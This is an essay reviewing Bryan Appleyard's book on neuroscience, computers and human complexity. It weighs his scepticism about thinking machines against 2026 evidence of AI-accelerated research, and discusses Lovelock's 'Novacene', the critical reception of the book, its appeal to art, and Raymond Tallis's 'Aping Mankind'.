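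The singularity also requires machines that help to build better ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks in 2026 looking for this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's staff studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Appleyard had said that the case for runaway progress rested wholly on chips, but by this account most of the recent speed-up comes from AI help.

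The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike the widow's call to the bank. Even so, people could now try to measure the mechanism that Appleyard called absurd in 2014. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit an obstacle.

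If a thinking machine is one that can do hard intellectual work, Appleyard was wrong about how far off it was. Proving a conjecture that had defeated specialists for 35 years counts as thinking well in any ordinary sense, though Simon's forecast of machines that can do every kind of work has still not come true.

If a thinking machine must have an inner life, the evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether any machine thinks. A computer running Lean would accept the same proof from a delighted mathematician or from a program that felt nothing. METR measured the pace of improvement, and Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness. Appleyard can fairly say that none of this bears on his claim that no physical description captures the richness of experience. But he can't defend his 2014 essays that way, because they were also about ability. In them he scoffs at "dumb computers"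 and at the hope of "real machine intelligence".

### *Novacene* and after

In 2019 Appleyard's name appeared on a book that welcomes superhuman machines, James Lovelock's *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence*. Lovelock also proposed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that the Earth regulates itself. Gribbin credits the book to Lovelock "with Bryan Appleyard" in a review titled *When Computers Rule the World*.

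Appleyard later described his work on a manuscript by James Lovelock in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, an essay for Noema magazine. Lovelock had written 55,000 words so peculiar that they baffled his publisher, who passed them to Appleyard. Appleyard first wondered whether Lovelock was deranged, then thought "Ah, I see!" Over three months he "shortened, clarified and organized the text", and added some poetry.

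In Appleyard's summary, Lovelock expects artificial minds that think thousands of times faster than people and could digest in minutes all human thought since the first cities. Lovelock calls them cyborgs and compares the gap between them and people to the gap between people and plants. He isn't alarmed, because the cyborgs would be as vulnerable to heat as humans are. The sun is slowly growing brighter, so they would need to keep the Earth cool, and the best way would be to preserve Gaia, people included. He also hopes that human consciousness, probably unique in the universe, will survive through them.

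The argument that cyborgs would need people because they would need Gaia is weak. Cyborgs who needed forests and plankton to keep cool would not obviously need human beings, since, as Appleyard writes in his own essay, "Without us, Gaia would carry on".

Appleyard's editing of *Novacene* does not show that he had come to believe in a superintelligent machine, a belief he had called a ridiculous faith five years earlier. In the essay he admires Lovelock enormously and compares the effect of his ideas to that of great art, but he presents the prediction as Lovelock's.

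His writing since ChatGPT launched in November 2022 is a better guide, and it includes reviews of at least two 2024 books on AI. In *Planet of the Algorithms*, his Literary Review piece on the essay collection *AI Morality*, he asks whether AI means the end of human dominance or humanity's supreme triumph, and answers, "The jury is still out." He also writes that a machine as competent as people, which he had treated in 2014 as a geek's fantasy, "subverts almost every assumption we currently make about ourselves".

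The other review, *What will remain of us if the machines take over?*, appeared in the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas and covers *The Atomic Human* by Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. Lawrence looks for what would be left of a person after machines had taken over every ability they could, and finds it in human limits. Even old friends have to work each other out by talking, whereas two computers can exchange everything they hold at once. Appleyard is still rude about the hardware, calling the computer on a desk "no better than a screaming baby", but he also writes that the machines "might win".

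He can hold both views because he accepts Lawrence's point that machines work only where people have removed uncertainty. A computer that runs in a cooled, guarded room would not work outside it, just as a telephone menu fails when a caller's problem doesn't fit the options. Machines could still come to run people's lives if people keep arranging their lives to suit the machines. Lawrence says people must make sure machines remain their servants. Appleyard agrees, but asks whether they will.

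## How did critics receive the book and its appeal to art?

Reviewers praised the book warmly, at least in the extracts its publisher chose to reprint. In the Literary Review, Steve Fuller called it a "literate and sensitive reflection" on how science changes people's understanding of themselves. James McConnachie of the Sunday Times described it as an "acerbic expose of the empty promise of the computer age". Michael Burleigh, in the Sunday Telegraph's magazine, called it a "beautifully written defence of human complexity" and recommended it to anyone who hates automated queuing. A bookseller's page for *The Brain is Wider than the Sky* carries all three extracts.

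Publishers choose review extracts to sell books, and the one from the New Statesman leaves out a criticism. In the extract, Helen Lewis-Hasteley calls Appleyard a gifted writer and then, after an ellipsis, says the book is always fascinating. The publisher cut a complaint that Appleyard's attempts to trace the effects of digital culture "occasionally go too far" and leave readers wondering what a paragraph has to do with neuroscience. Lewis-Hasteley added that readers never mind, so the cut hid a fault without reversing the verdict. The Sunday Times was also Appleyard's own newspaper, and some of the well-known people quoted on the bookseller's page, such as Clive James and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, praise Appleyard in general and don't mention this book.

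Goodreads users liked the book a little less than critics did. Of the 72 who rated it, 44 gave it four or five stars and eight gave it one or two.

### Does the book hang together?

Anthony Daniels, a doctor who also writes as Theodore Dalrymple, shared Appleyard's doubts about neuroscience but found the book "rather diffuse". He thought each chapter was clear enough, but that the reader had to deduce the central theme, which perhaps wasn't clear even to Appleyard. Daniels decided that the theme was hubris, a word Appleyard doesn't use. A commenter on Skeptical Doctor's *Book review in the Spectator* (2011), a blog post about Daniels's review, thought Daniels had been generous. The commenter had dipped into the book and gone from Hamlet to Heisenberg to the philosopher George Berkeley in about two pages. Down To Earth's *Will computers take over?* calls the range and pace "at times dizzying"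 and mentions the pop singer Cheryl Cole, Bill Gates and C. S. Lewis.

Goodreads reviewers disagreed about whether the book was unified. One would have preferred separate essays. Another thought it repackaged Appleyard's recent journalism and wasn't sure it had a thesis. A third agreed that some chapters read like magazine articles but saw "a thematic unity of purpose" in them, because they keep returning to people who use a reductive model to understand something too complex for it.

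That theme does connect the chapters, and Appleyard might add that a book against simple solutions shouldn't have a simple plan. But his chapters mostly don't affect one another, as the parts of a complex system do. He could cut the pages on telephone menus without weakening the ones on brain scans. This helps him, because his poor argument about creativity doesn't weaken his warning about financial models. But a reader who hates telephone menus may also feel she has a reason to doubt neuroscience, when he has given her none.

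### An ageing writer's complaint?

Daniels asked whether laments like Appleyard's are "merely those of ageing people unable to keep pace" with a world they fear and dislike. He had heard people say that the world was getting worse for as long as he could remember, but he answered that "false alarms do not mean that there are no true alarms".

Readers disagreed about how hostile Appleyard was to technology. The listener who took notes on his RSA talk, *The Brain is Wider than the Sky*, called him "a bit of an anti-tech guy, though he denies it", and thought he took a reasonable concern too far. The National considered him a gadget man, and a Goodreads reviewer wrote that he was "no Luddite". His feelings about gadgets don't settle much, though, because a longtime critic of technology can still be right about a particular danger, and others can check whether he is.

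Daniels therefore rebuts a bad reason for ignoring Appleyard, but he does not show that Appleyard's alarm is justified. He does offer a little evidence from his own life. As a younger man he spent months in remote places, perfectly content though unable to contact his friends, but by 2011 he grew anxious if he was away from his email or mobile phone for too long. This is better than a general lament because it compares one person with himself, though Daniels allows that time, as well as technology, may have changed him.

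A further difficulty is that anyone who argues from how things used to feel may be misremembering. Lewis-Hasteley reviewed Appleyard's book alongside a collection, edited by John Brockman, on how the internet changes the way people think. One contributor, Paul Kedrosky, wondered whether he really used to have more big, deep thoughts before he spent all day connected or only remembered it that way.

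Steven Pinker, in the same collection, thought the mind's influence on technology was more interesting than technology's influence on the mind. He argued that the web took off because graphical interfaces suited the way people already think, and that designers were moving on to speech and movement. If he is right, a bad telephone menu is a clumsy early design, and companies have a reason to replace it before customers limit themselves to what it can handle. Appleyard could fairly answer that companies also profit from designs that serve the company better than the customer.

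### Complexity or a difference in kind?

Andrew Langridge, a Goodreads reviewer who admired the book, made a more searching criticism. Langridge pointed out that science has a strong record of solving complex problems once thought intractable, helped by the regularity of nature. In Langridge's view, human affairs are different because relations between people, and between people and their world, are of a different kind from those between objects, not because they are more complex.

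When a man bids at an auction by raising his hand, a physiologist can describe how his nerves and muscles lifted it. However detailed, that description will leave out the fact that he made a bid, which depends on the rules of the auction and on what he and the auctioneer take each other to mean. A man who was only stretching might have moved in exactly the same way.

Langridge's point would substantially change Appleyard's argument. If people differ from objects only by being more complex, the argument weakens whenever scientists get better at understanding complex systems. Forecasters, for example, predict storms far better than they did fifty years ago. But if people differ in kind, more detail of the same sort won't help, and a physiologist would have as much trouble explaining a nod between friends as explaining a whole society. Appleyard already needs a difference like this for his claim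 that no physical description captures an inner life, because that claim would apply even to a toothache, which needn't be complex. So the argument from complexity, which the book's subtitle emphasizes, is the weaker of his two.

Langridge asserts the difference in a few lines without arguing for it. A materialist could accept it and still regard everyone at the auction as wholly physical. The difference also wouldn't rule out artificial minds, since a machine might learn to make bids and promises as children do, by dealing with people who already make them.

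### Art as a guide

Appleyard proposes that people look to art. In his first chapter he calls it the best guide there has ever been to what people most deeply are and what they are becoming.

Some neuroscientists would explain art through their own subject. Standpoint quotes Semir Zeki of University College London, who regards the artist as a kind of neuroscientist and says that the way art arouses aesthetic experience "can only be fully understood in neural terms". Appleyard attacked this sort of work in the RSA talk. According to the listener, he thought it absurd to treat activity in the temporal lobe, a region at the side of the brain, as enough to explain what an artist or a viewer felt.

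An obvious objection to Appleyard is that judgements about art only express taste. If one person loves Wagner and another can't sit through him, no measurement will show who is right. On this view, art gives people beliefs but no knowledge. A harsher critic would add that people use their taste to feel superior to others, and that this is why Appleyard ranks art so highly.

But readers can disagree about how good a work is and still learn from it. In Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, a dying judge remembers a syllogism from his schooldays: Caius is a man, men are mortal, therefore Caius is mortal. He had always accepted it about Caius, but he can't believe that it applies to him. Readers already know that people die, but the story can give them a better idea of what it is like to discover that fact about oneself, without stating a theory of it.

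A healthy reader can't easily tell whether Tolstoy got it right, though, and a skilful writer can make a false picture just as vivid. Poems that made war sound glorious convinced many people who had never seen a battle. Soldiers who had seen one could correct them, so what a reader learns from a poem depends partly on evidence from outside it.

Even if art gives knowledge, that alone doesn't establish Appleyard's claim that it is the best guide. A poem may show a depressed woman that somebody else has felt as she does, but she can't learn from it how common the feeling is or whether a drug would help. Art may well be the best guide to what an experience is like, but Appleyard needs a separate argument to rank it first on other questions about people, such as why they have the experience.

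Appleyard's publisher, Weidenfeld & Nicolson, claims on his behalf that machines can never do the same. That claim is hard to defend if readers judge a story by whether it seems true to life, because they could judge a program's story by that standard too. Tolstoy wrote about dying without having experienced it. Appleyard could answer that Tolstoy had at least feared death, and that readers want to hear from someone who has. That is a good reason to value Tolstoy's story more, but a program's story might still show a reader something true about herself.

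The hope that art will lead society also has an ugly precedent. In *Rembrandt as Educator* (1890), the German writer Julius Langbehn attacked science, technology and the materialism of city life, and wanted an age of art to replace the age of science. The historian George Mosse traced some of the intellectual origins of National Socialism to Langbehn and like-minded writers. Appleyard ends his book with a clearly similar hope, that an age of quick, simple solutions is giving way to something much finer.

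The Langbehn precedent doesn't refute Appleyard, because a false or dangerous set of ideas can contain a true one. It would count against him only if the harm came from what the two men have in common. Much of the danger in Langbehn came from his nationalism. He wanted to recover supposedly German virtues that he found in the *Volk*, the nation imagined as a single people with its own spirit. One of those virtues was simplicity, which Appleyard's book argues against.

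People can use the same tactic against science. George Walden, who praised Appleyard in Standpoint, recalls that J. D. Bernal helped to found molecular biology and also endorsed Trofim Lysenko, whose mistaken theory of plant genetics Stalin supported. Bernal's politics don't show that molecular biology is wrong, but a precedent can still suggest what to watch for. If governments are to listen to art before technocrats, someone has to decide which artists they hear and what those artists mean, and that person's taste will have political power.

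### Raymond Tallis's parallel attack

Raymond Tallis's *Aping Mankind*, published the same year, attacks similar claims about the brain with far more philosophical argument. Tallis is a doctor who spent years studying stroke and epilepsy. He uses "neuromania" for the belief that people are their brains, and "Darwinitis" for the belief that evolution explains human behaviour and institutions as well as human origins. Drees (2011), in a review also titled *Aping Mankind*, points out that Tallis does not oppose the sciences or believe that each person has a separate soul. Levy, in *Peer Review*, says the book is about hubris, a theme Daniels had to infer in Appleyard's book.

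Tallis is good on what experiments leave out. Parry (2011), in *Raymond Tallis Takes Out the ‘Neurotrash’*, describes Tallis's attack on a study in which Zeki and Andreas Bartels scanned people while they looked at pictures of the people they loved. Tallis objects that love is not a response to a picture, or even one continuous state like being cold. He says it includes jealousy, guilt and times of not feeling in love at all. He is questioning whether the researchers captured the experience at all, which is a more basic objection than Appleyard's doubts about cause and effect in his own scan.

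Tallis also gives the reason Langridge wanted for the difference in kind. Garson explains, in a review also titled *Aping Mankind*, that Tallis's account begins with the opposable thumb. The thumb let early humans grasp many different objects, which gave them the idea of choosing between objects and of using things, including their own bodies, as tools. Pointing then drew their attention to the same things, and with language they built the shared human world that Tallis accuses neuroscience of leaving out. His theory is speculative, but Appleyard mostly offers examples instead of a theory.

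Philosophers took more notice of Tallis than of Appleyard, and many disliked his book. Daniel Dennett accused Tallis of "refutation by caricature", according to Parry, a charge that would also fit Appleyard's account of reductionism. Fuller, in *Man's Best Friend*, reports that his philosopher friends find Tallis flippant and crude, and attributes this to jealousy. Tallis wrote his book largely out of anger at *Straw Dogs* (2002), in which the philosopher John Gray calls the human being "an exceptionally rapacious primate" and dismisses progress as a fantasy. Appleyard's publisher, however, printed praise from Gray, among other writers.

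Garson admires Tallis's criticism of popular neuroscience but finds two mistakes running through the rest of his argument. In one, Tallis argues that seeing something yellow can't happen in the brain because nothing there turns yellow, though a thing can represent a colour without having it, as the word "yellow" does in black ink.

The other mistake is to treat a partial explanation as no explanation. Researchers have worked out how simple memories form in *Aplysia*, a sea slug. Tallis objects that this can't account for the richness of human memory, and concludes that neuroscience has no account of memory at all. Garson answers that the slug's mechanism may still be a crucial part of the explanation. Appleyard makes a similar mistake when he concludes, in Daniels's summary, that people are no nearer to understanding themselves. A woman whose husband asks the same question every ten minutes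 understands him better once a doctor explains which part of his brain is damaged, even if nobody can tell her what his experience is like.
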